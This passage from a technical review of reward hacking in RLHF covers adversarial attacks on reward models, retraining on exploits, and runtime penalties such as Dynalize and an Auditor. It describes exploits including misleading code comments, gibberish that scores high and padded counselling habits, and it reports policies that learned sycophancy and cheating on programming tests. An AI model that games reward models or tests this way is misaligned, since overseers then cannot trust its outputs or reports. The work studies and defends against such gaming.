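| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% | 93% |
| "# bad" after correct lines, "# good" after wrong ones | 93% | 22% |

The mathematics result comes from a formatting difference in the benchmark. Correct solutions always put the final answer in a box, while wrong ones put it under a heading, and the reward model seems to have relied partly on that difference.

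The misleading comments lowered accuracy for all ten reward models, by 35 to 86 percentage points, and left eight of them below 50%. A wrong program with comments describing it as good is therefore a high-scoring bad response for nearly every model tested. Adv-RM would probably have avoided such programs, because the second reward model would have scored them highly too.

Hand-written changes can expose a shared weakness, but only if somebody has thought of it. Wu and colleagues designed theirs without reference to any particular reward model, and they expect learned attacks to do more damage. Some changes are also less neutral than intended. For example, the language model they used to paraphrase the texts may occasionally have altered the meaning.

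#### Automated edits and the size of the search

A program can also choose the edits, keeping those that raise the score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edited rejected responses until they outscored the chosen one. The search could run for up to 512 rounds of 256 candidates each, or about 131,000 candidates in all. They tested 100 prompts with three rejected responses each. Before the attack, the reward models had correctly ranked all of these responses below the chosen one.

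Simple changes such as typos and swapped words succeeded in 93% of cases against a standard 3-billion-parameter reward model. Token replacements guided by the reward model's gradients succeeded in 95%. Replacements that a language model proposed as plausible in context succeeded in 99%, after an average of 49 rounds. This last method needs no access to the reward model's internals.

These rates seem to contradict the 0% strict success of synonym swaps in the Adv-RM experiments. One reason for the difference is that Bukharin and colleagues tried at most 100 variants of each response, and Tamber and colleagues found that small search budgets make reward models look more robust than they are. Tamber and colleagues also used a standard that was easier to meet. The edited response only had to outscore the chosen one, and no gold model checked that it was still bad, so an edit that happened to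 correct a wrong number would have counted as a successful attack.

Random additions were much less effective than searching for changes. Inserting an unrelated sentence into a good response raised the score in only 2.3% of cases, whereas a long enough search almost always found a change that the reward model scored incorrectly.

### Starting from a policy that writes bad answers

In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) introduced REFORM, a method that trains a policy to write the kind of responses people rejected. They do this by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in a preference dataset and training the policy on the result. They then use the reward model to guide the policy, one token at a time, towards the bad responses that score highest.

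At each step, the method takes the five most likely next tokens $v$ under the misaligned policy $\pi^-$ and picks the one with the largest value of

$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far. The first term favours tokens that raise the score, and the second favours tokens that the policy finds natural. Suppose one token has a probability of 50% and leads to a score of 1.0, while another has a probability of 10% and leads to a score of 2.0. With $\alpha = 0.5$, their values are 0.65 and 0.85, so the method picks the second token. With $\alpha = 1$, they are 0.31 and −0.30, and it picks the first.

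REFORM can also run the same procedure in reverse to find good responses that score low. A policy trained on the correct labels writes good responses, and the reward model steers it towards those with the lowest scores. Adv-RM searches only for bad responses that score high.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method with Mistral 7B on two datasets about helpfulness and safety. It was better than random changes and prompted rewrites at finding good responses with low scores. For bad responses with high scores, the ones a policy would exploit, it did no better than those simpler methods. It found more of these bad responses when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text became less readable, so the researchers kept the limit at five.

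One limitation is that the reward model was trained to score complete responses, while REFORM uses it to score unfinished ones. The researchers accept this as an approximation that earlier work had found useful. Another limitation is that the dataset's preferences determine which responses count as "bad". In one of their examples, a user asks how to steal someone's personal data. REFORM's misspelled answer scores 6.0, compared with 3.4 for the chosen response and 2.8 for the rejected one, but all three answer the question. The misspelled answer's score is plainly too high, but the chosen response isn't good behaviour either. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest that people could label the responses REFORM finds before anyone trains on them, which would bring back some of the human work that the method avoids.

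### Judging exploits from inside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, argue that disagreement between reward models is a poor signal for exploits like sycophancy, because models trained on the same data share the bias. Their method needs only the target reward model. A policy called the Hacker is trained to get high scores, while a classifier called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal representation of each response to estimate the probability that the response is genuinely good. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so it has to keep finding new exploits as the Auditor learns to recognise the old ones.

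The Auditor needs examples of exploits to learn from, and Beigi and colleagues select them from the Hacker's responses with two measurements. Let $y_w$ and $y_l$ be the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt, and $y_h$ the Hacker's. The first measurement, $C$, is the cosine of the angle between two directions in the representation space, one from $y_l$ to $y_w$ and the other from $y_l$ to $y_h$. The second is the Hacker's excess reward:

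$$G = \max\left(0,\; \frac{r(y_h) - r(y_w)}{|r(y_w) - r(y_l)|}\right)$$

A response is suspicious if $(1 - C)\,G$ is large, meaning that it outscores the preferred response by moving in an unusual direction. If the preferred response scores 2, the rejected response scores 1 and the Hacker's response scores 4, then $G = 2$. The suspicion score is then 1.6 if $C = 0.2$, but only 0.1 if $C = 0.95$.

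This measure may have a similar blind spot. If the preferred response is longer than the rejected one, the direction between them will probably partly reflect length. A padded response could then move in much the same direction and look genuine.

The evidence that the Hacker finds exploits Adv-RM misses is indirect. Beigi and colleagues retrained reward models on the exploits each method found, then trained Llama policies with 8 billion parameters against those reward models. The policies gave in to users' wrong objections in 43.1% of cases with the Hacker's exploits and 47.6% with Adv-RM's. They cheated on programming tests in 32.3% and 36.4% of cases, respectively. The Hacker's exploits seem somewhat better targeted, but these figures measure the policies' behaviour, not how many exploits each search found.

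The study also reports that a Hacker trained only to exploit programming rewards became 22.5% more sycophantic, although nothing directly rewarded sycophancy. The tendency to exploit may therefore carry over to another task even when a particular exploit fails on another reward model.

### Gibberish that no rewrite would reach

All the methods so far start from readable text and mostly stay close to it. The gibberish study by Zhang and colleagues instead applies a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary to the attack policy's output before the reward model scores it, so the policy can explore text outside natural language. The policy learns only from the target reward model's scores, without a second reward model. Readers can easily judge the result to be bad because it is recognisable as gibberish, so an exploit would count even if every reward model scored it highly.

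The main target was a Skywork model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. One version of the scrambling produced the average score of 33.6 mentioned earlier, about twice that of GPT-5's answers. A second version averaged 43.8, and all 800 of its test responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Both versions also worked against a reward model built on Qwen, where at least 93% of the responses outscored the reference.

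Scrambling alone doesn't produce these scores, and neither do random strings of tokens. In the second version, the text scored −18.2 on average before the attack policy was trained, and it beat the reference only 1.1% of the time. So only certain kinds of nonsense score high, and reinforcement learning can find them by optimizing for the score.

Spot checks can miss those regions. When the researchers truncated the first version's responses, the average score was about 7 at 1,792 tokens and rose above 30 only at the full 2,048. A tester who examined only the first three-quarters of each response would not have noticed the problem.

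Paraphrases, typos and word swaps test a reward model near ordinary text, so passing such tests is weak evidence about its scores elsewhere. However, an ordinary policy is unlikely to move far from such text. Suppose the starting model gives each token of a gibberish response a probability of one in a thousand. A policy that reliably wrote 2,048 such tokens would have a KL divergence of about 14,000 nats (2,048 × log 1,000), and a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 would subtract about 140 points from its reward. The best gibberish scored about 26 points higher than GPT-5's answers. Zhang and colleagues trained their attack policy with no KL penalty. A policy that does have one would incur a much smaller penalty for a readable exploit, such as a repeated prompt or a needless list.

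## Does training on the exploits that were found close them?

After a search finds high-scoring bad responses, developers can label them as bad, add them to the preference pairs and retrain the reward model. Researchers did a version of this long before anyone automated the search. They relied on ordinary policy training to expose the weaknesses and asked people to judge the policy's latest outputs.

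### Fresh labels on the policy's latest outputs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared video clips of one or two seconds, and a reward model learned from their choices. Labelling continued throughout training, so the reward model kept receiving comparisons of the policy's current behaviour.

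The researchers also tried collecting every comparison at the start. The reward model then captured only part of the goal, and policies that maximised it sometimes behaved strangely. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. In their offline runs, people judged only samples from the starting model. In their online runs, people kept judging samples from the current policy, and the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times, each time on all the labels collected so far.

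Fresh labels improved summaries but made no real difference when the task was to continue a story in a cheerful or vivid style. In the paper's table of human evaluations, labellers preferred the online policy's summaries 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news articles, although the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. Repeating such runs with human labels is expensive, and the researchers warn that results vary considerably between runs.

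The labellers preferred the online policy's Reddit summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time, yet 71% of the sentences in those summaries were copied whole from the post. In summaries of news articles, 98% of the sentences were copied. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to confirm that a summary was accurate. Continuous labelling made quality control harder, so the researchers didn't catch this in time. Fresh labels can correct a reward model that has drifted away from its labellers, but they also train it on any shortcuts the labellers take.

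After this experience, the researchers recommended working in batches. Developers would train the policy against a fixed reward model, collect labels on the policy's outputs, retrain the reward model and repeat.

#### Repeating the cycle four times

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this batch cycle for four rounds, collecting preferences on 1,000 prompts in each. They used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold reward model with 7 billion in place of human labellers.

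In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergence, as long as each round restarted the policy from the original supervised model. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

Pooling the comparisons from every round worked best. Part of that advantage comes from the amount of data, since the pool grows with each round and more data by itself reduces overoptimisation. But reward models trained on only the latest batch, which was no larger than the first, also prevented the collapse, so labels on current outputs help even without extra data. Averaging the weights or scores of reward models from different rounds was no better overall than using the latest reward model, at least for the smaller models.

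Policies that continued from where the previous round had ended did much worse. Their average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model had been retrained on fresh labels. A better reward model may therefore not correct a policy that has already overoptimised. The 2022 scaling formula predicts a gain from repeated retraining, but that gain depends on the policy changing only a little in each round. Wolf and colleagues trained for 6,000 steps every round, long enough for the policy to pick up exploits before the next batch of labels arrived.

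### Adv-RM's retraining loop

Adv-RM does without labellers by assuming that its search reliably finds bad responses. An adversarial response can then go into the data as rejected without anyone reading it. For the chosen response, Bukharin and colleagues take an ordinary answer to the same prompt from the starting policy. The target reward model must score this answer below the adversarial response but above the starting policy's average, a minimum meant to exclude poor answers. The target model therefore ranks all of these pairs incorrectly.

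They add about 1,000 such pairs to the original preference data and train a new reward model from scratch. Then they attack the new model, add the exploits they find, and train again. After two rounds the attack no longer works, so they stop.

The accuracy of the labels depends on how many of the exploits found by the search are real. In the attacks on three leading reward models, human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the exploits. At the lower figure, about one new training pair in five would have a wrong or doubtful label.

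#### A longer plateau, a similar peak

Bukharin and colleagues trained Llama policies with 8 billion parameters against the repaired reward models. With real preference data, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model. In the synthetic experiment, the gold reward declined very little, but its peak was only slightly higher than with an ordinary reward model. Adversarial training mainly delayed the decline in quality, which made the choice of stopping point less critical.

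RRM, which trains on responses taken from other prompts, was a strong competitor, but its policies were less stable. The two methods change the data in different ways, so developers could combine them. The repair barely changed ordinary accuracy, which rose from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench.

Around 1,000 adversarial pairs gave the best final policy, and using more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect overfitting, because the adversarial responses are not very diverse. If most of them repeat the prompt, for example, adding more provides little new information. Rounds of attack and retraining after the second brought almost no gain.

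The whole process takes three times as much computation as ordinary RLHF:

| Stage | Hours on A100 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Training the first reward model | 32 |
| Two adversarial policies | 384 |
| Two retrained reward models | 64 |
| Training the final policy | 192 |
| Total with Adv-RM | 672 |
| Total for ordinary RLHF | 224 |

Nearly all the extra cost is in training the adversarial policies. Retraining a reward model is cheap by comparison.

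### Fifteen thousand pairs, and the policy still found exploits

Baldo and colleagues also retrained on known exploits, with much less success. During an earlier run with their counselling reward model, a language model had listed 20 undesirable habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. The habits included asking several questions at once, restating the patient's words at length, and explaining the science behind a simple exercise.

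The researchers built new preference pairs from responses generated during training. Each chosen response showed none of the listed habits and scored above the 75th percentile on the original reward model. Each rejected response answered the same prompt and showed at least one habit. This produced about 15,000 pairs, which they added to roughly 30,000 original ones.

The retrained reward model was right on 78.61% of test pairs, compared with 78.48% for the original. But when the researchers trained a policy against the retrained model, the policy's score on MindEval, the counselling benchmark, again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

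A new search after retraining found 15 habits, at least six of which match or closely resemble habits on the original list of 20. "Stacked multi-part questions" is on both lists under the same name, and the close resemblances include long restatements before a question and lectures on clinical rationale. Baldo and colleagues describe the new habits as mostly different from the original ones, which understates this overlap. The lists don't show how common each habit was, so retraining may have made the recurring ones rarer, but it evidently didn't remove them.

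Much of the original list concerned padding, but one of the new entries describes nearly the opposite problem, replies that end a conversation with a bare "Night." or "Talk soon." The rejected responses were probably longer than the chosen ones, so the retrained reward model may have learned to favour replies that are too short. Fein and colleagues found a similar overcorrection in reward models whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length.

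### Why both results can hold

Bukharin and colleagues measured how long a policy could train before it got worse, while Baldo and colleagues looked at whether it eventually got worse. A reward model that only delays the decline would do well on the first measure but fail the second. The training runs also differed. With an ordinary reward model and real preference data, Bukharin and colleagues' policy was at its best after about 80 steps. Baldo and colleagues trained theirs for 200 steps of 512 responses each, or about 100,000 responses.

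Adv-RM stops retraining when its own attack fails. This shows that the reward model now resists one search method, run with one 8-billion-parameter policy and guided by one second reward model. Ordinary policy training isn't constrained by a second model, so it may reach exploits that this search misses.

The exploits also differ. Adv-RM found gibberish, repeated prompts and text without punctuation, which are far from ordinary answers and which almost anyone would label as bad. The counselling exploits are habits within otherwise competent replies, and some are faults only when repeated. Opening one reply with "Okay" does no harm, but opening 60% of replies that way does. A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect the repetition. A preference pair can't capture it either, because marking down a reply for "Okay" teaches the reward model that the word is always bad.

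Baldo and colleagues tried to solve this by showing the reward model more of the conversation. They trained a policy on simulated conversations in which it wrote up to four replies, and the reward model scored each reply with the earlier ones as context. The MindEval score still rose and then fell, and some of the same habits reappeared.

#### Chosen responses that the flawed model liked

Another possible reason is that Baldo and colleagues used the flawed reward model's own scores to select the chosen responses. Suppose that a score is the true quality of a response plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses in the top quarter by score are then about 1.8 points above average, of which about 0.9 points are quality and 0.9 are errors in their favour. Training on these responses as good examples can teach the new reward model to repeat the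 old one's mistakes, except for those already on the list.

Adv-RM's chosen responses have the same problem to a lesser degree. Under the same assumptions, taking every response above the average leaves an error of about 0.56 points. These responses also come from the starting policy, before it could learn the target's weaknesses, whereas Baldo and colleagues took theirs during training, when the policy was already adapting to the reward model.

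The Bradley-Terry loss adds to the difficulty because it depends only on the difference between two scores. If the old reward model gives the chosen response 1 point and the exploit 3, retraining can lower the exploit's score to 0, which is the intended repair, or raise the chosen response's score to 4, which also rewards any flaws in that response. Either change puts the chosen response 1 point ahead and gives the same loss of 0.31.

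*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) addresses this choice directly, though in control tasks, not language models. Its method keeps a hand-written reward function fixed and learns a correction to add to it. For each pair that the original function ranks wrongly, an extra loss term keeps the correction close to zero on the preferred behaviour, so most of the change falls on the worse behaviour. Another term discourages changes where the original ranking was right. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method reached good policies with substantially fewer preferences than learning a reward function from scratch. The preferences were simulated, and the method needs a reference policy to compare against.

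Neither language-model study distinguishes between these explanations. Repeating the counselling test with psychologists picking the chosen responses would show how much the selection mattered.

### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues conclude that a policy will probably find other exploits after each repair, so their method, Dynalize, leaves the reward model unchanged and corrects its scores while the policy trains. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent responses and their scores. Labels mark the responses that scored above the average for their prompt, because training is about to make those more likely. GLM 5.2 looks for flaws that recur among them and describes each as a penalty that a judge can check on a single response.

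At most one new penalty joins the active list at a time, after a check that it doesn't duplicate an existing one. A smaller language model then checks every response against the whole list, and the policy receives the reward

$$r_t(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j\in\mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the list of penalties active at step $t$, and $h_j$ is 1 if the response shows behaviour $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. A response that scores 1.4 but shows two penalised behaviours gets 0.4, which puts it below a response that scores 1.0 and shows none. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it. The search runs in the background, so training doesn't have to wait for it.

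| Task and benchmark | Reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, MindEval (1–6) | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Creative writing, EQ-Bench (0–100) | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize reduced the policies' decline after their peak to a small one and, unlike Adv-RM, also raised the peak noticeably. It also beat using the reward model alone in the multi-turn experiment and when the reward model had been retrained, so Dynalize and retraining can work together.

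At the end of ordinary training, over 90% of counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 habits, and the average reply showed more than four. With Dynalize, the average reply showed fewer than two. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps of being penalised, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate until the end.

Without penalties, repetition also spread to the model's reasoning traces, which the reward model never scored. In creative writing, the share of traces that named the online forum where the prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues suggest that habits rewarded in the final answer can carry over to the reasoning before it, which would make that reasoning less useful for monitoring the model.

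#### Who decides what counts as a flaw

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and also judged both benchmarks, which could favour Dynalize. For counselling, the researchers had two other language models rescore the same conversations. Dynalize's lead over the last 50 steps averaged 0.45 points with GLM 5.2 as the judge and 0.46 and 0.64 with the other two, so the counselling result doesn't depend on that one judge.

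The benchmark overlaps with the penalties, though. By far the largest gain was on MindEval's criterion for natural language free of formulaic phrases, which is close to what many of the penalties target. The score on that criterion rose from 2.52 to 3.66, while scores on the other four, which include clinical accuracy and ethical conduct, rose by an average of 0.29 points.

Some of the penalties are also debatable. One applies to replies that preface an observation with a phrase like "tell me if this misses the mark", which a counsellor might consider good practice. The reward model learned its preferences from clinical psychologists, and Dynalize allows a language model to overrule them. Language models also scored the results, so psychologists' views of the trained policies would be valuable evidence.

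Dynalize can penalize only exploits that have already appeared. The share of replies beginning with "Okay" grew as fast as in ordinary training until a penalty covered it. The judge also has to read every response, which adds computation to each step.

### An auditor that discounts suspicious scores

Adversarial reward auditing, the method of Beigi and colleagues, trains its second component, the Auditor, to recognise the Hacker's exploits before the policy starts training. Developers then freeze the Auditor and use it during ordinary reinforcement learning. They multiply the reward for each response by the square or cube of the Auditor's estimated probability that the response is genuinely good.

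In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model gave genuine answers and exploits almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. Multiplying the reward by the square of the Auditor's estimate leaves a genuine answer with 79% of its reward and an exploit with 4%, if each has the average estimate for its group. This only works for positive scores, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08.

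The study also includes a direct test of retraining, which compares the reward model retrained on the Hacker's exploits with the original reward model plus the Auditor. These are the results for the Llama policies with 8 billion parameters:

| Training | Gives in to wrong objections | Summary length in tokens | Cheats on programming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
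| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining reversed about three-quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, but less than half of the increase in cheating. In the sycophancy experiment, it also lowered the helpfulness score from 79.2 with the original reward model to 70.4 with the retrained one. The score with the Auditor was 78.6.

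Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to retraining being a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is frozen, so it is also a one-time fix. Their stronger argument is that the Auditor has already faced a Hacker trained to evade it, while an ordinary policy is not explicitly trained to do so. A policy could still learn to evade the Auditor, since doing so raises its reward.

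The Auditor also works best on the kinds of exploit it was trained on. In a separate test, ordinary training led to cheating in 61.3% of programming tasks. An Auditor trained on cheating reduced this to 19.6%, while one trained only on sycophancy reduced it to 48.2%. Transfer between sycophancy and length was much better. An Auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average summary from 347 tokens to 178, nearly as much as one trained on length, which cut it to 162.

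The method needs access to the reward model's internals and took about 72 hours on eight A40 GPUs. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss exploits that move a response in the same direction as a real improvement, and that it doesn't address faults in the preference data. Ziegler and colleagues' experiment had such a fault, because the labellers preferred the copied summaries. An Auditor trained on those labels would have been unlikely to flag the copying.

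## How is a repaired reward model tested, and what do side-by-side tests show?

Bukharin and colleagues stopped repairing their reward model when their own attack no longer worked on it. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on their reward model and had outside judges score the policy's answers. Researchers also measure how many held-out preference pairs a reward model ranks correctly, and how the gold reward changes while a policy trains on the reward model. A reward model can do well on one of these four tests and badly on another.

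### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Pair accuracy takes the least compute to test because it requires no policy training. Much of the evidence for removing style biases is pair accuracy, including the gains on RM-Bench's Hard split. Pair accuracy predicts best-of-N results fairly well. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,865 prompts on which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They scored 113 reward models on it, then had each one choose the best of 16 responses on seven other tasks, such as mathematics and coding. The correlation between benchmark score and task performance was 0.87.

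With reinforcement learning, the link between benchmark score and policy quality was much weaker. Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO on 17 reward models. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good ones. The exceptions were reward models built on a different model from the policy, or trained on different prompts, which produced much worse policies even when they scored near the top of the benchmark. A repair that adds a few points to a reward model's accuracy may therefore not improve the policy trained with it.

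An accurate reward model can still train a policy slowly, partly because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to all the responses the policy is likely to write, even if it ranks them perfectly. The minimum training time grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of those scores, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises the minimum tenfold. In the paper's experiments, the gold reward rose more slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were close together than with much less accurate models.

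A repair that narrows the gaps between scores could delay reward hacking just by slowing the policy's training. Plotting the gold reward against KL divergence, as in the 2022 curves, helps to rule out this explanation, but plotting it against training steps doesn't.

A reward model's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the test responses. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model on responses from other language models and another on the policy's own responses. The first was right on 76.2% of pairs from other models but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy. The second was right on 63.0% and 66.0%, respectively. The first would score higher on an ordinary benchmark, but reward models of that kind worked poorly for training the policy and tended to cause reward hacking.

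Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how much a policy loses by training on an imperfect reward model. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, and proxies of similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The most informative test pairs for PPO paired a very good response with a middling one, while those for best-of-N, which optimises less aggressively, paired a middling response with a poor one.

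### How a tiny average error can ruin a policy

Wen and colleagues call the loss from an imperfect reward model regret. It is the gap between the best achievable gold reward and the policy's own, divided by the full range of gold rewards that policies can reach within the same KL budget. Regret can be as high as possible even when the average error on the data is close to zero. Suppose a language model can answer a prompt in only three ways, and the test data contain them in the same proportions as its own output:

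| Response | Share of the data | True reward | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Poor answer | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

The average error is 0.001 × 3 = 0.003. Among pairs that contain two different kinds of response, the reward model ranks 99.6% correctly. But a policy that maximises the score writes nothing except the exploit, so its true reward falls from about 0.5 to −1, the lowest possible value. With best-of-N, the outcome depends on N:

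| N | Chance of choosing the exploit | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.97 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.26 |

A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The best policy under a penalty of weight $\lambda$ multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is its score. The exploit starts 500 times rarer than the good answer but scores 1 point higher, so it becomes more common than the good answer once $\lambda$ falls below 1/log 500, or about 0.16.

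This mismatch arises when the exploit is rare enough in the data to have little effect on the average error, but the optimisation is strong enough to reach it anyway. If the data cover every possible response well, a low average error guarantees a good policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error and $p$ the smallest share of the data that any response has. Maximising the score without a KL penalty then loses at most $\varepsilon/p$ in true reward compared with the best policy. In the example, that limit is 0.003/0.001 = 3, and the actual loss is 2. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 would take an average error below 0.0001, even with only three responses. Any particular page of text makes up an extremely small share of a real dataset, so the guarantee is practically useless for language models.

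### What the other three tests miss

An attack searches for rare exploits directly, so it could find the one in the example even if that exploit made up very little of the data. But the attack's success rate doesn't measure how likely ordinary policy training is to reach the same exploit. A policy trained with a KL penalty, for example, would probably never write the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, since Tamber and colleagues found that reward models look much more robust when the search is short.

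Measuring the gold reward during training shows what a policy actually reaches. Coste and colleagues explain that researchers generally choose a gold model much larger than the proxy, to mimic how human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. But even a large gold model can't reveal a bias it shares with the proxy.

Wolf and colleagues argue that comparing the mean proxy and gold rewards can hide mismatches among the highest-scoring responses, which influence the policy most. They instead put both rewards on a common scale and compare their whole distributions using a statistical distance called the maximum mean discrepancy.

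Outside benchmarks and human judgement don't depend on a gold model, and they come closest to measuring what developers care about. But a bad result doesn't prove that the reward model is at fault. Wen and colleagues point out that the reinforcement learning may also be to blame. Most studies use an AI judge instead of people, and that judge may favour the same style as the reward model.

### Eight remedies on one small model

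Most developers of these repairs tested them against an unrepaired reward model and a few rivals, each with its own data and models. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared eight remedies under the same conditions. One of them, Preference as Reward (PAR), is their own. It leaves the reward model alone and reshapes its score:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^m)\big)$$

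The reference responses $y_{\text{ref}}^m$ come from the starting policy, and $M$ is 10 by default, although a single reference works nearly as well. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the result is the reward model's estimate of the chance that the new response beats a reference. A response that scores 2 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, and one 5 points above gets 0.993. Raising the score by another 5 points adds less than 0.01, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

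The researchers started all their models from Gemma2-2B and trained them on about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback. The standard reward model was right on about 70% of test pairs. For WARM they averaged five reward models, and for ODIN they used the original losses. They trained each policy with PPO for one epoch (one pass through the prompts), with a KL penalty weight of 0.005. DeepSeek-V3 compared the final policies with the starting policy on AlpacaEval 2.0 and graded them on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

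| Method | Win rate, adjusted for length | Average length | MT-Bench (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 50.0% | 899 | 4.56 |
| Standard reward model | 0.1% | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 | 1.36 |
| Penalty on large scores in reward-model training | 0.0% | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Clipping the score | 0.0% | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Standardising the score | 0.03% | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid of the score | 47.6% | 1,556 | 4.82 |
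| WARM | 60.7% | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Rescaling between running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 | 5.06 |

ODIN was the only method designed to stop policies from raising their scores by writing more, but the policy trained with it ended with the longest responses. ODIN's training removes the correlation between score and length on ordinary preference data, but the correlation may return on the strange text that a collapsing policy writes. The policy could also exploit features other than length. In one example from the run with the standard reward model, a user asked for slides about chips in aerospace, and the policy answered with a meaningless string of technical and cosmic words.

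WARM prevented the collapse for one epoch. When Fu and colleagues extended training to two epochs for the three methods with the highest win rates, the win rate declined under WARM and the minimum-maximum rescaling but held steady under PAR. The decline under WARM matches the delayed collapse in its original experiments.

A policy that wins 0.1% of comparisons has broken down completely, and a developer would have stopped training long before then. In a separate run, raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 was enough to improve the win rate. The table therefore ranks the methods by how well they hold up under a fixed, heavy amount of optimisation, not by the best policy each can produce. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little for the best checkpoint and mainly makes it matter less when training stops. WARM may have been at a disadvantage because its five learning rates ranged only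 from 0.000003 to 0.000007. Ramé and colleagues used a tenfold range, which probably made their reward models more varied.

Another measurement helps explain why capping the reward worked. The reward model's estimate of the chance that a response beats the reference tracked DeepSeek-V3's judgments up to about 0.8 (a reward 1.4 points above the reference's) and became unreliable above that. Methods that change the reward model itself were less well calibrated overall.

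The problem was worse for some base models than others. In further runs on another dataset, which compared PAR only with the unshaped reward, Gemma2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B collapsed under PPO without PAR, but Qwen3-4B-Base improved gradually with or without it. Two of the authors also judged 200 comparisons from a Gemma2-2B run with PAR. They agreed on 78% of them, and their win rates for the policy, 70.0% and 71.5%, were close to the AI judge's 68.5%. Nobody made a similar check of the WARM and ODIN results.

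### One method against nine alternatives

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, ran ensembles, WARM, ODIN and InfoRM in one study, again alongside a method of their own. They define the energy of a layer's input or output as the sum of the absolute values of its activations. In the final layer of the policy, the energy lost between input and output rose during reinforcement learning, and it rose most for responses that GPT-4 identified as reward hacking. Their method, EPPO, penalises this change:

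$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - \eta\,\big|\Delta E_{\text{start}}(x) - \Delta E_{\text{trained}}(x)\big|$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the energy loss in the final layer of the starting or trained policy, and $\eta$ is the penalty weight. Like PAR, EPPO leaves the reward model unchanged.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B policies on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each ensemble had five reward models, and WARM averaged six. GPT-4 compared EPPO's responses with those of each alternative, seeing each pair in both orders. Comparisons not counted as wins or losses were ties.

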